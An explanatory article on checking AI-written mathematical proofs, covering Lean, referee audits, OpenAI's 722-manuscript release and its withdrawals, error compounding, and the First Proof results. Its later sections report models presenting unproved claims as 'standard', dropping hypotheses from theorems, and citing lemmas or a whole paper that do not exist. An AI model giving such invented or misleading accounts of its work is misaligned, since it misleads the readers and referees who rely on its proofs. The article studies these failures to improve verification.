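# The verification bottleneck in AI-assisted theorem proving

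## What does it mean to check a proof, and what changed when models began to write them?

A mathematical proof is an argument that establishes, by logic alone, that a statement is true. Finding a proof used to take longer than checking it. A mathematician might spend years on a proof that colleagues could then check in weeks or months. For a growing share of problems, language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write proofs faster than people can check them. Anyone who wants to rely on these proofs has to wait for the checking, and this delay is the verification bottleneck.

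### Informal and formal proof

A theorem is a statement that has a proof. A lemma is a smaller statement that someone proves on the way to a theorem. A standard first example is the theorem that the square root of 2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. To prove it, suppose √2 = p/q, with the fraction in lowest terms. Squaring gives p² = 2q², so p² is even, and therefore p is even. Write p = 2k. Then 4k² = 2q², so q² = 2k², and by the same reasoning q is even too. Then 2 divides both p and q, which contradicts the assumption that p/q is in lowest terms. So no such fraction exists.

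This is an informal proof, written in ordinary mathematical prose that leaves routine steps to the reader. One omitted step is the lemma that a whole number with an even square is itself even (if p were odd, say p = 2m + 1, then p² = 4m² + 4m + 1, which is odd). Another is the fact that every fraction can be written in lowest terms. Most readers supply both without noticing. In a research paper, a "routine" step can take a specialist an afternoon, and two specialists may disagree about which steps are routine.

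Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives the definition of formal proof that David Hilbert introduced about a century ago. A proof is a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which every Aᵢ is either an axiom, fixed in advance, or follows from two earlier entries, some statement Aⱼ and the implication "Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ". Checking such a list takes no insight, since one only has to confirm that each line is an axiom or find the two earlier lines it follows from. Mathematicians accepted this as the official definition of proof but continued to write their proofs in prose. Nesterov knows of nobody who has tried to submit an article that strictly followed Hilbert's system. In practice, checking an informal proof means satisfying oneself that somebody could write out the formal one.

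Software has made it practical to write out formal proofs. A proof assistant is a program in which people, and now models, write formal proofs and have the computer check them. The main one in current AI work is Lean. Its kernel, a small program, accepts or rejects each formal proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. Most Lean proofs also build on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems in which human reviewers vet each addition. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Mathlib as covering much of the undergraduate curriculum and a substantial amount of graduate-level material. For example, Mathlib already includes the irrationality of √2, so Lean users can cite it by name.

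### What a referee does, and what a review can find

Before a journal publishes a paper, an editor sends it to one or more referees, specialists who advise on whether the result is correct, new and interesting enough. Some referees go through every line, but referees have also always sampled, concentrating on the steps that look most likely to fail. They also derive a key lemma or constant in their own way to see whether they get the same result. They take cited theorems as given and, up to a point, take the author's word.

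Journals keep most referee reports confidential, but one public collection of reviews shows the mix of things reviewers check. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published ten results that an internal model had found, in areas from coding theory to group theory. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), who helped to produce the collection, recorded what each of 18 assessments of individual chapters had covered. One reviewer of the first chapter recalculated its central constant, ½ log₂(2π/e) ≈ 0.6044, and got the same value, but did not claim to have rederived all the estimates around it. Reviewers of the third chapter stressed the need to carefully match the conventions of the results it imports. Three of the ten chapters had a single assessment each.

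Sienicki and Sienicki sort what a review can find into four outcomes, and their scheme works for any proof, whoever wrote it:

- A *confirmed error* is a false statement, an invalid inference, a violated hypothesis or a counterexample that others can reproduce. Had the proof above argued that 4 divides p² and therefore 4 divides p, a reviewer could reply with p = 2, and that would be the end of it.
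- An *unresolved gap* is a necessary step without enough justification for anyone else to verify it. The step may well be true. The reviewer has no counterexample, only a place where the written argument does not get from one line to the next.
- An *omission the reader can fill* is a missing or compressed derivation that a competent reader can restore without changing the claim, such as the lemma about even squares. In the tenth August chapter, the manuscript called one optimization "direct" without showing the steps, and the audit puts it in this category.
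- *Checking left incomplete* describes the review and not the proof. The reviewer did not go deep enough into some step, or some cited result, to judge it either way.

The boundaries between these categories are less clear than the definitions suggest. Whether a missing step is an unresolved gap or a fillable omission depends partly on who is trying to fill it. The eighth August chapter had two assessments, and neither confirmed an error. One recommended minor revision, and the other recommended major revision because several analytic passages were too compressed for anyone to verify independently. The audit records the checking as incomplete, with possible unresolved gaps, rather than averaging the two recommendations. That seems right, because an average of "probably fine" and "cannot tell" would not describe either review.

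Reviewers also make mistakes. An early review of the sixth chapter reported what looked like a reversed condition in a lemma. The reviewer had worked from text that software extracted from the PDF, and the extraction had dropped an overbar that turned the probability of a success into the probability of a failure. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula but did not apply to the one in the manuscript, so the project withdrew it. An apparent error therefore needs checking against the original source before it counts as confirmed.

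No confirmed error in a main result survived across the 18 assessments. This is encouraging for the ten results, but it does not mean that human reviewers verified all ten proofs from end to end. Much of the reassurance comes from reviewers who stated which parts they had not checked.

### Vibe-proving

Referees could check only parts of a proof partly because mathematicians have a strong norm against posting a proof online unless they believe it. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, described this norm in a radio interview, Science Friday's *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math* (2026). Authors can still be wrong, but the norm usually means that at least one person who understands the subject has gone through the argument and will answer for it. A proof written by a language model comes with no such assurance, and Riehl concluded that mathematicians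 should demand more of a proof written by AI than of one written by a human.

Vibe-proving means getting a proof from a language model by prompting, without working through each step oneself. The name imitates "vibe coding", the same habit in software. Users of the Lean community's forum were using the term by September 2025, in a thread West started called *Vibe Proving* (West, 2025). West had OpenAI's GPT-5 write a Lean proof by repeatedly making a small change, reading Lean's error messages and trying again, until the file compiled with no errors and no "sorry", the word Lean users type in place of a step still to be proved. West asked whether it matters how one got the proof if one understands the final theorem.

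One participant said yes if the goal is to get Lean to accept the proof, but perhaps not if the goal is to learn something. Another agreed that any means would do, provided the user first checks the theorem and every definition it depends on. A third disliked the word "vibes" because it suggests that the user has no idea what the model is producing, and proposed "nanny-proving" to reflect the amount of supervision involved.

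By the spring of 2026 the word had a wider and riskier sense. In the Science Friday interview, the host asked whether a person who does not understand a problem could ask a model to solve it. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said yes, but "often it will be vibe wrong", and the hard work of checking the answer would remain. He had looked at the papers posted to the main mathematics preprint server in September 2025 that mentioned the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem with a million-dollar prize. Of about 12 papers, 11 were, as far as he could tell, nonsense from AI tools.

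Both senses fit the definition, but they leave very different amounts of work for a checker. In West's version the kernel checks every step, and a person has to understand only the statement and its definitions. If the output is prose, possibly nobody has checked any of it when it appears online. Prose also has no equivalent of "sorry", so a model or a person can pass over a missing step with "clearly", and only a reader who knows the subject will notice. A mathematician who borrows an idea from a model and then works out every line is not vibe-proving in either sense.

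### From Olympiad problems to 722 manuscripts

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, and wrote its proofs in ordinary prose. Former medalists graded them at 35 points out of 42, a gold-medal score. The checking was still easy to organize because there were only five proofs, all short and on problems with known solutions. A Google DeepMind model got the same score with official certification, according to Liu.

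Research problems were harder to grade than Olympiad problems, and assessors did not always agree on whether a solution was correct. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten lemmas from their own current research. Liu reports that experts judged about five of OpenAI's solutions correct, and that a majority of assessors accepted six from Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent. OpenAI conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. The number of results was also small. In late March, Litt knew of perhaps three problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős that AI had solved entirely on its own.

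Liu's chronology continues in May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture on unit distances, which limits how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians verified the argument and wrote an explanation of it. In July Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomial maps. The counterexample was an explicit formula, and others verified it within a day in Isabelle, another proof assistant. The ten results of August 1 followed, all with Lean proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000 in tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

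Then on October 6, 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. They fall into 372 families, each a group of papers around one result, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the unreleased model behind them had tried about 4,000 problems. That is a yield of around 9%. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. By the company's own estimate, in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Multiplied out, the 372 results come to about 1,100 hours, or a little over half a working year for one person. (The figure presumably leaves out the thousands of attempts that led to nothing.)

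According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI presented 63% of the 372 problems in the release as fully solved, and presented solutions of special cases for another 27%. Counterexamples made up 78 of the 372, or 21%. A reader can sometimes test a counterexample directly, as with the Jacobian formula, but most of the other results are general arguments that somebody has to follow from beginning to end. Some are long, such as the 199-page paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function.

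No single group of referees could cover the range of subjects. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 families in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics (the mathematics of finite arrangements), as well as a selection from logic, quantum computing, probability and other fields. One family concerns a faster way to multiply matrices. Another states that five colors are not enough to color the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always get different colors.

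The manuscripts had not all been checked to the same extent. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, which leaves about 215 problems for which readers had only prose. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean version could have issues, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

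By November a major proof could appear without a conventional paper. On November 20 Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about the prime numbers. According to Liu, Alpöge released it as a Lean formalization of about 17 million lines with a short explanatory note.

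## Why can one gap bring down a whole proof?

One false step can turn an otherwise sound argument into a proof of something untrue. Replacing 2 with 4 in the proof that √2 is irrational gives an example. Suppose √4 = p/q, with the fraction in lowest terms. Squaring gives p² = 4q², so 4 divides p², and therefore 4 divides p. Write p = 4k. Then 16k² = 4q², so q² = 4k², and by the same reasoning 4 divides q. Then 4 divides both p and q, which contradicts the assumption that p/q is in lowest terms. This would mean that √4 is irrational, but √4 equals 2, which is rational.

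The algebra is correct, and the same plan works for √2. The only error is the inference from "4 divides p²" to "4 divides p", which fails when p = 2. That inference is a load-bearing step, meaning the conclusion doesn't follow without it. A proof supports its conclusion only if every load-bearing step holds.

Each step in a proof takes earlier steps as given, so good work elsewhere cannot make up for a bad step. Many other kinds of argument can tolerate a flaw. A historian with ten documents can still have a case if one is forged, and an Olympiad contestant can earn most of the seven points for a problem with a slightly incomplete solution. Extra material in a proof helps only if it provides another complete route to the same conclusion, as when a lemma has two separate proofs and one fails. Some mistakes, such as a wrong date in the introduction or a faulty remark about a special case, do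 not affect the result because no later step uses them.

### A proof as a dependency graph

A dependency graph is a map of a proof that shows which statements rely on which others. For the proof about √2 it has seven entries:

| Label | Statement | Relies on |
|---|---|---|
| L | A whole number with an even square is even | its own short proof |
| 1 | √2 = p/q, in lowest terms | supposed, for contradiction |
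| 2 | p² = 2q² | 1 |
| 3 | p is even, so p = 2k | 2, L |
| 4 | q² = 2k² | 2, 3 |
| 5 | q is even | 4, L |
| 6 | Contradiction, so no such fraction exists | 1, 3, 5 |

Suppose a referee finds that the proof of L is wrong. Steps 3 and 5 lose their support because they use L directly. Step 4 uses step 3, so it loses its support too, as does the conclusion. Only the supposition and its square remain. If the fault is in step 4 instead, steps 5 and 6 lose their support, but step 3 is unaffected, and anyone who needed only that step can still use it. A statement that loses its support may still be true, and someone may find another way to prove it.

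The arrows in such a graph must not form a loop, because a statement that relied on itself, even indirectly, would have no support. Mathematicians call a graph of arrows without loops a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

Some AI systems build the graph as they work. Danus, which Liu describes, is a group of AI agents that share a DAG of verified facts. Its design imitates a research group of junior students with an administrator and an outside expert. Running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Danus solved a problem about matroids (structures that generalize linear independence) in about five days. GPT-5.5 Pro on its own found no solution.

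Danus works in natural language, not in Lean, so a "verified" fact can enter the graph and later turn out to be wrong. Whoever finds the mistake can follow the arrows forward from that fact, list everything that relied on it, and leave the rest alone. A checker who wants to know only whether the final theorem holds can follow the arrows backward from the theorem and skip the many facts from a long search that lead nowhere. With an ordinary paper, somebody first has to reconstruct the arrows from phrases like "by the above" and "as in Section 3".

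A paper's dependency graph also extends beyond the paper, because the theorems it cites are proved elsewhere. If one of those proofs fails, so do the arguments that rely on it, whether or not their authors learn of the error.

### One sign, three papers

This happened with the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October. Retraction Watch reports that the sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. One of the three was titled *Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds*.

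The subject is related to the Hodge conjecture, which concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations. Topologists describe the holes in a shape with cohomology classes. The conjecture predicts that classes of a certain kind, the Hodge classes, are all algebraic, meaning that they come from smaller shapes inside the original one that are also defined by polynomial equations. Weil classes are particular Hodge classes on certain abelian varieties, which are shapes whose points can be added together like numbers.

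Proofs exist in some dimensions. *Cycles on abelian 2n-folds of Weil type from secant sheaves* (2025) gives one for a large family of six-dimensional abelian varieties, those whose discriminant, a numerical invariant, is −1. From this it deduces the result for all four-dimensional abelian varieties of Weil type, so an error in the six-dimensional proof would also remove this support for the four-dimensional theorem. The OpenAI manuscript dealt with dimension eight.

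A smaller example from topology shows how much can depend on one sign. If wind blows over the surface of a ball from the south pole to the north pole, the air is still at exactly two points, the poles. Topologists give each still point a whole number, its index, and the sum of the indices depends only on the surface. When the sum is zero, a classical theorem of Heinz Hopf guarantees that some wind pattern on that surface has no still point.

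The index of the starting point is +1. The index of the end point is −1 in three-dimensional space but +1 on a surface. Suppose someone uses the three-dimensional rule on the surface by mistake. The sum becomes 1 − 1 = 0, so Hopf's theorem seems to apply and to show that wind can blow everywhere on a ball without a still point. With the correct sign, the sum is 2 and Hopf's theorem does not apply. The conclusion is also false, because another well-known theorem rules out any such wind. The two still points and the citation were correct, but a second paper that began "take a wind on the ball with no still point" would be about something that does not exist, even if the rest of its argument were careful.

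OpenAI's three withdrawals therefore amount to one error, which matters to anyone estimating an error rate from them. The shared error also explains why a line-by-line check of the two dependent papers could have missed the problem, if the checker took the construction as given, as referees usually do with cited results. According to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, OpenAI attached an explanation of the flaw to each withdrawn paper. A company spokesperson told reporters that OpenAI tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it cannot fix.

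Human authors have had the same experience on closely related questions. In *Algebraicity of cyclotomic Weil Hodge cycles*, Terasoma (2002) announced a proof that certain Weil classes are algebraic. He withdrew it ten days later, citing a fatal mistake.

### Small error rates over many steps

Longer proofs have more places to go wrong. Suppose a proof has n steps that must all be correct, the writer gets each one right with probability p, and errors in different steps are independent. Then the whole proof is correct with probability pⁿ. For 200 steps at 99% reliability, this is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. At 99.9% reliability, it is about 82%.

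| Reliability per step | 50 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 13% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

To have a 95% chance of getting a 200-step proof entirely right, a writer must average no more than about one error in every 3,900 steps. A proof of that length is probably wrong if the writer's accuracy is 99% per step and probably right if it is 99.9%, a difference few people would notice from reading a page or two of the writer's work.

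Zhou and Li (2026), in *SCOPE*, tested this arithmetic on formal proofs that Lean checks. They trained a language model with 135 million parameters to write complete proofs for induction identities, polynomial inequalities and divisibility problems. These proofs contain many whole numbers that have to be correct. On 48 held-out examples similar to its training data, the model got 96% of the tokens right. On a separate suite of 218 problems, Lean accepted none of its proofs.

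Those two figures come from different sets of problems, so comparing them is less reliable than it looks. A fairer test is a control set of 20 problems from the same distribution as the training data, where one proof passed. The power law predicted a pass rate of about 3%, given roughly 15 load-bearing elements per proof, which implies that the model got each element right only about 79% of the time. At 96%, more than half of the proofs should have passed. The likely reason for the difference is that most tokens in a Lean proof are routine syntax, which is easy to predict and raises the average score, while the difficulty is in the numbers.

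One pass out of 20 is weak evidence for any law. Zhou and Li got better evidence by corrupting 2,617 correct proofs. The results followed the power law except in some cases where the proof did not depend on the corrupted numbers, which fits the definition of a load-bearing step. The model is tiny by 2026 standards and the problems are narrow, so these figures don't show how often a current model makes mistakes.

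The independence assumption is the weakest part of the calculation, and Zhou and Li's own later results go against it. In a redesigned system, the model only chose which operation to apply next, while ordinary software did the arithmetic and wrote out the Lean proof. With this system, 117 of the 218 problems passed, and in all 101 failures the first error came at the last step. The errors had a common cause that a formula treating every step alike would not have revealed. At each decision, the model was working from information that was one step out of date. Once Zhou and Li gave it the current information, 191 problems passed.

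When errors share a cause, the chance of a fully correct proof can be much higher than pⁿ. As an extreme case, imagine a model that misremembers a basic convention in one proof out of 100 and gets all 200 steps of that proof wrong, but otherwise makes no mistakes. It gets 99% of its steps right and also 99% of its proofs.

Steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose 195 of the 200 steps are routine, each with a 99.99% chance of being correct, and five are hard, each with an 80% chance. If the errors are independent, the whole proof has about a 32% chance of being correct. If a specialist then checks the five hard steps and finds them correct, that chance rises to 98%, although the specialist has read only a fortieth of the steps. This supports the way referees have always sampled proofs, which works as long as they can tell which steps are hard.

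Without assuming how errors are related, we can only give a range for the probability that a proof holds. The chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of each step's chance of failing, and the whole proof can be no more reliable than its least reliable step. For 200 steps at 99.9% each, the probability that the proof holds is therefore between 80% and 99.9%. At 99% per step, the sum of the failure chances exceeds one, so the range is 0% to 99%. The 13% is best read as a warning about long proofs with scattered mistakes, not as a forecast for any particular paper.

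### What makes a gap fatal

A failed proof does not make its theorem false. The faulty argument about √4 can be repeated for √8, with the inference that if 8 divides p², then 8 divides p. This is wrong, since 8 divides 4² = 16 but does not divide 4. Still, √8 is irrational, and the proof needs only a small repair. If 8 divides p², then 4 must divide p, so p = 4k for some integer k. Then 16k² = 8q², so q² = 2k², which makes q even. Since p is also even, this contradicts the assumption that p/q is in lowest terms.

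The same mistake can be repaired in the proof for √8 but not in the proof for √4. In both proofs, the false step is too strong a claim. For √8, a weaker statement is true and is enough for the rest of the proof to work. For √4, no repair is possible because the conclusion is false. A checker who finds a bad step therefore also has to work out how the later steps use it, and whether a true statement could replace it.

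Another kind of repair changes the theorem. Suppose someone claims that √n is irrational for every whole number n above 1, using the step "if n divides p², then n divides p". The claim is false for n = 4. But the step is correct whenever no square larger than 1 divides n, as with 2, 3, 5, 6 and 10, and adding that condition makes both the theorem and its proof sound. The corrected theorem no longer covers √8, even though √8 is irrational, so anyone who cited the original for n = 8 needs another argument.

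OpenAI's revisions in October included repairs of both kinds. Besides withdrawing three manuscripts, the company revised 14, and 金融界 lists the changes as repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and an update to one outdated citation. Leech and colleagues call repairs like these normal in frontier mathematics. That seems fair, but some of them matter more than others. Updating a citation affects nobody, and people can keep using a theorem as before once its proof is repaired. When a statement is corrected, though, everyone who relied on the old version has to check whether the new one still covers their case.

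The 17 affected manuscripts are about 2.4% of the 722. This figure is a minimum, because it includes only problems found in the first days. Liu reports that an AI verification agent later found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. But a mistake can be anything from a misprint to an error that invalidates the theorem, and a count of papers with mistakes doesn't distinguish between them.

Zheng (2026), in *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit*, shows how to make the distinction in a real case. Zheng audits a 2025 paper from the refereed journal *Communications in Mathematical Physics*. That paper uses a computer calculation to show that a certain operator from fluid dynamics is invertible except in one direction. A companion analysis uses this result to study whether solutions of the Euler equations, which describe an ideal fluid, can become infinite in finite time.

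Zheng sorted the mistakes by what depended on them. A *printed typo* is a wrong formula in the text where the surrounding proof or the code already uses the right one. For example, one lemma starts a sum at 1 instead of 0, but the later calculation correctly starts it at 0. A *certificate error* is a failure in something the proof needs. How conspicuous a mistake is doesn't affect its category, so even a one-character slip in the code is a certificate error if the calculation relies on it.

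The audit found 11 defects that affect the proof. One recorded test of a bound is five times too weak, the code never evaluates two rectangular blocks of terms in a sum, and one equation has two signs reversed. Another defect comes from multiplying bounds without regard to sign. For example, if K lies between 2 and 3, then 5K is at most 15, which uses the upper bound on K, but −5K is at most −10, which uses the lower bound. Using the upper bound in both cases gives the false result that −5K is at most −15, when K = 2 gives −10.

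Running the program again would not have exposed such mistakes, because the program would have repeated them. Exact arithmetic did not help either. It prevents rounding errors but cannot supply a missing block of terms. The published journal version corrected none of the audited items.

Zheng's audit finds that the published calculation does not prove what it is supposed to prove, but it does not refute the theorem or the paper's theoretical argument. In the terms of the √n examples, nobody yet knows whether the flawed proof is for a false claim, as with √4, or a true one, as with √8. Earlier audits of famous computer-assisted proofs often found errors that people could repair, which is reason for some optimism. Zheng cites a partial check of the four-color theorem in 1982 that found mishandled cases. Some of them required changes to the method, but the theorem still held.

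Proofs by calculation may still be more fragile than conceptual ones. Zheng argues that a local gap in a traditional proof may leave the main idea intact and suggest how to repair it, whereas one wrong computed bound can invalidate every bound that depends on it. The damage depends on the margin. If a later step needs a quantity to be below 200 and the corrected bound is 120 instead of 113, the proof still works. If the step needs the quantity to be below 115, the proof needs a better estimate or a different argument. Only a recalculation can show which is the case. Zheng plans a simpler proof that relies much less on the machine. Until a valid proof appears, the companion work on the Euler equations depends on an input that may well be true but that the published calculation does not establish.

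## What do the errors in model-written proofs look like?

When a language model attempts a research problem, its proof may contain wrong signs or constants, but often the error is a plausible sentence in place of the hardest part of the argument. That sentence may call a false claim "standard" or cite a paper for a lemma that the paper does not contain. Most of the well-documented examples come from First Proof, because specialists there explained what was wrong with the models' answers.

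### First Proof

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed their ten lemmas as questions in *First Proof*. They had an unpublished proof of each, roughly five pages or less, and kept the proofs encrypted until February 13 so that a model could not look up the answers. They also tried ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think on the questions, and each author wrote an analysis of the best attempts. Only the answers to questions 9 and 10 were essentially correct. For question 5, the models stated the right result but sketched or garbled parts of the proof.

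The companies' unreleased systems did better. OpenAI's five likely successes were on questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. The company also believed at first that its proof for question 2 was correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it for clearer versions after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts.

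Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions of Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia on ten questions, with no human help while it was working. Both versions offered proofs for the same six questions and returned nothing for the other four. Experts accepted nine of the 12 proofs, including at least one for each of the six questions, although two of the seven experts consulted on question 8 thought the better of its two proofs was incomplete. Of the three rejected proofs, one interpreted a definition in an outdated way, one applied a theorem without a condition it needs, and one did not explain well enough how its local constructions fit together.

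In a second round in June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) collected ten new problems and ran four AI systems on them. All four were built on publicly available models, and three were academic harnesses, programs that call a model many times and combine the results. Thirty specialists formally refereed the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written each one. When a proof had an error or gap, referees asked for minor revisions, which counted as a pass, if they would trust any competent specialist to fix it without seeing the correction themselves. Otherwise, they asked for major revisions or rejected the proof.

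| System | Main model | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich, Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil returned nothing on problem 6 because of server errors, and timeouts corrupted some of Momus's runs. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof. The organizers planned a third batch for August to October 2026.

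The other 22 submissions failed. In nine of them, according to the editors' summaries, a central step relied on a source that did not supply it. Several others were openly presented as only partial solutions, so a referee would not have to search for the gap.

### Unproved claims presented as standard

Martin Hairer's question in the February round concerns the Φ⁴₃ measure, μ, a probability distribution from quantum field theory over random fields in three dimensions. Adding the same smooth function ψ, not identically zero, to every field gives a shifted version of μ. Hairer asked whether μ and its shifted version are equivalent, meaning that exactly the same events have probability zero under both.

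Adding 1 to a single random number with a bell-curve distribution makes some events more likely and others less likely, but it makes no possible event impossible, so the original and shifted distributions are equivalent. With infinitely many independent bell-curve numbers with mean 0, the running average tends to 0 with probability 1. Adding 1 to every number makes the running average tend to 1 instead. Mathematicians call two distributions mutually singular when, as here, some event is certain under one and has probability zero under the other. A field has infinitely many components, so either answer to Hairer's question is conceivable.

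In some attempts, the model started from the free field measure, written ν, a simpler bell-curve distribution over fields that do not interact. Its reasoning amounts to four lines:

1. μ is equivalent to ν.
2. ν is equivalent to the shifted ν, because smooth shifts do no harm to this distribution.
3. By line 1, the shifted μ is equivalent to the shifted ν.
4. Therefore μ is equivalent to the shifted μ.

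Lines 2 to 4 are fine. Line 1 is true in two dimensions, where the four lines would be a correct proof, but it is false in three dimensions because μ and ν are mutually singular. So the model assumed a stronger equivalence of measures to prove the one Hairer had asked about.

Knowing that line 1 is false does not settle whether μ and its shift by ψ are equivalent either. Hairer explains that, if one allows fractional dimensions, μ and ν stop being equivalent at dimension 8/3, whereas the borderline for the shifted measures is exactly 3. In dimension 3, μ and the shifted measure are not equivalent. To prove this, Hairer and Jacopo Peroni looked for an event that distinguishes the two measures. They took a cubic expression in the part of the field with frequencies up to N, averaged it against ψ, and divided by a power of log N. Under μ, this quantity tends to zero as N grows. Shifting the field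 by ψ adds a term that, before the division, grows at least as fast as log N, so if the power is less than 1, the quantity no longer tends to zero. The event that it tends to zero therefore has probability one under μ and probability zero under the shifted measure.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, call this kind of error premise smuggling. To look for it, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight proofs for questions 1, 2 and 5 of the February round, none of which was correct. One proof for Hairer's question stated line 1 above almost word for word and called it "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", with no citation. On a manual reading, all eight proofs depended on at least one unsupported premise, but an automated search found no citation that was definitely invented.

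They also built a detector that searched for phrases such as "well-known", "clearly" and "standard argument", then used another model to check whether each flagged sentence made an important claim without support. All five sentences the detector confirmed did make such a claim, but they came from only four of the eight proofs.

The result of eight out of eight is weak evidence of how often current models do this. Eight proofs are very few, and Flash was a small 2025 model, weaker than the ones First Proof tested. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also chose the three questions because the post-mortems had already reported unsupported premises or invented citations there. The four proofs the detector missed are more informative. In those, the model had used a genuine result in a setting where it does not hold, so there was no telltale phrase to find.

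### Real theorems without their hypotheses

Shmuel Weinberger's question in the February round produced a clear example involving the Euler characteristic, which for a surface made of flat faces is the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. If we treat each point of the cube's surface as the same as the point directly opposite, we get a new shape with half as many vertices, edges and faces, so its Euler characteristic is 4 − 6 + 3 = 1. The cube's surface is a double cover of the new shape, since two points of the cube's surface correspond to each point of the new shape, and the cube's Euler characteristic is twice as large.

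This always works for finite shapes, so their double covers always have an even Euler characteristic. Weinberger had asked whether a certain kind of space can exist, and several attempted proofs, including Aletheia's rejected one, used this rule to argue that it can't. The space would have an infinite cover that, apart from some subtleties about fractions, has no more holes than a single point, so the cover's Euler characteristic would be 1. But the cover would also be a double cover, so by this rule its Euler characteristic would have to be even, which is a contradiction.

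The error is applying the doubling rule to an infinite space. The rule says that a double cover has twice the Euler characteristic of the space it covers, which is a theorem for finite spaces but can fail for infinite ones. Weinberger's post-mortem in *First Proof* gives a counterexample, an infinite space with Euler characteristic 1 that is a double cover of another space with Euler characteristic 1. Because every topologist knows the rule, a reader who sees it applied has no particular reason to stop, and will find the error only by asking whether the space is finite.

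Omitting one word from a cited theorem can also invalidate a proof. Problem 5 of the June round was to determine whether a certain randomly evolving system can have more than one stable long-run distribution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof cited a theorem as if it held for every starting point, when it holds only for "almost every" starting point, which allows exceptions with total probability zero. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions. ProofCouncil, which uses the same underlying model, solved the problem with a new approach that all three referees rated essentially flawless.

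Momus made a more obvious mistake on problem 2, which concerns Möbius bands, strips whose ends are joined after a half-twist. Richard Schwartz had proved that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. His theorem is about paper, which bends but does not stretch. Momus applied it to the maps in the problem, which do stretch the strip.

### Invented and inexact citations

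Some proofs cite lemmas or papers that do not exist. Andrew Blumberg, who set question 5 in February, reported that several runs attributed made-up lemmas to a well-known paper, and that one run made up an entire paper and credited it with the result.

More often the source is real but does not contain the claim. Problem 3 of the June round is simple enough to show what can follow. Take some weights that add up to 1, and for each one toss a coin that lands heads with probability p. Add up the weights of the coins that land heads. On average the total is p. The problem is to find the values of p for which the total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights.

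With p = 0.4 and three equal weights, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two coins land heads. The chance of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4, so the inequality fails. The difficult range is p up to 1/3, where mathematicians suspect the inequality always holds. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who set the problem, could prove it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

The UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both claimed to prove the result for the whole range up to 1/3. Each relied on two lemmas that it attributed to published work, but the referees could not find them there. The referees constructed an explicit counterexample to the UCLA version of the first lemma. They also observed that even a slightly weaker statement than ChatGPT's version would settle a form of an open conjecture.

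A false citation can also leave a referee unable to decide. On problem 8, ProofCouncil claimed that a key fact was in the literature. One of its sources covered only a special case, and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time trying to prove it. They had some ideas but didn't find a proof.

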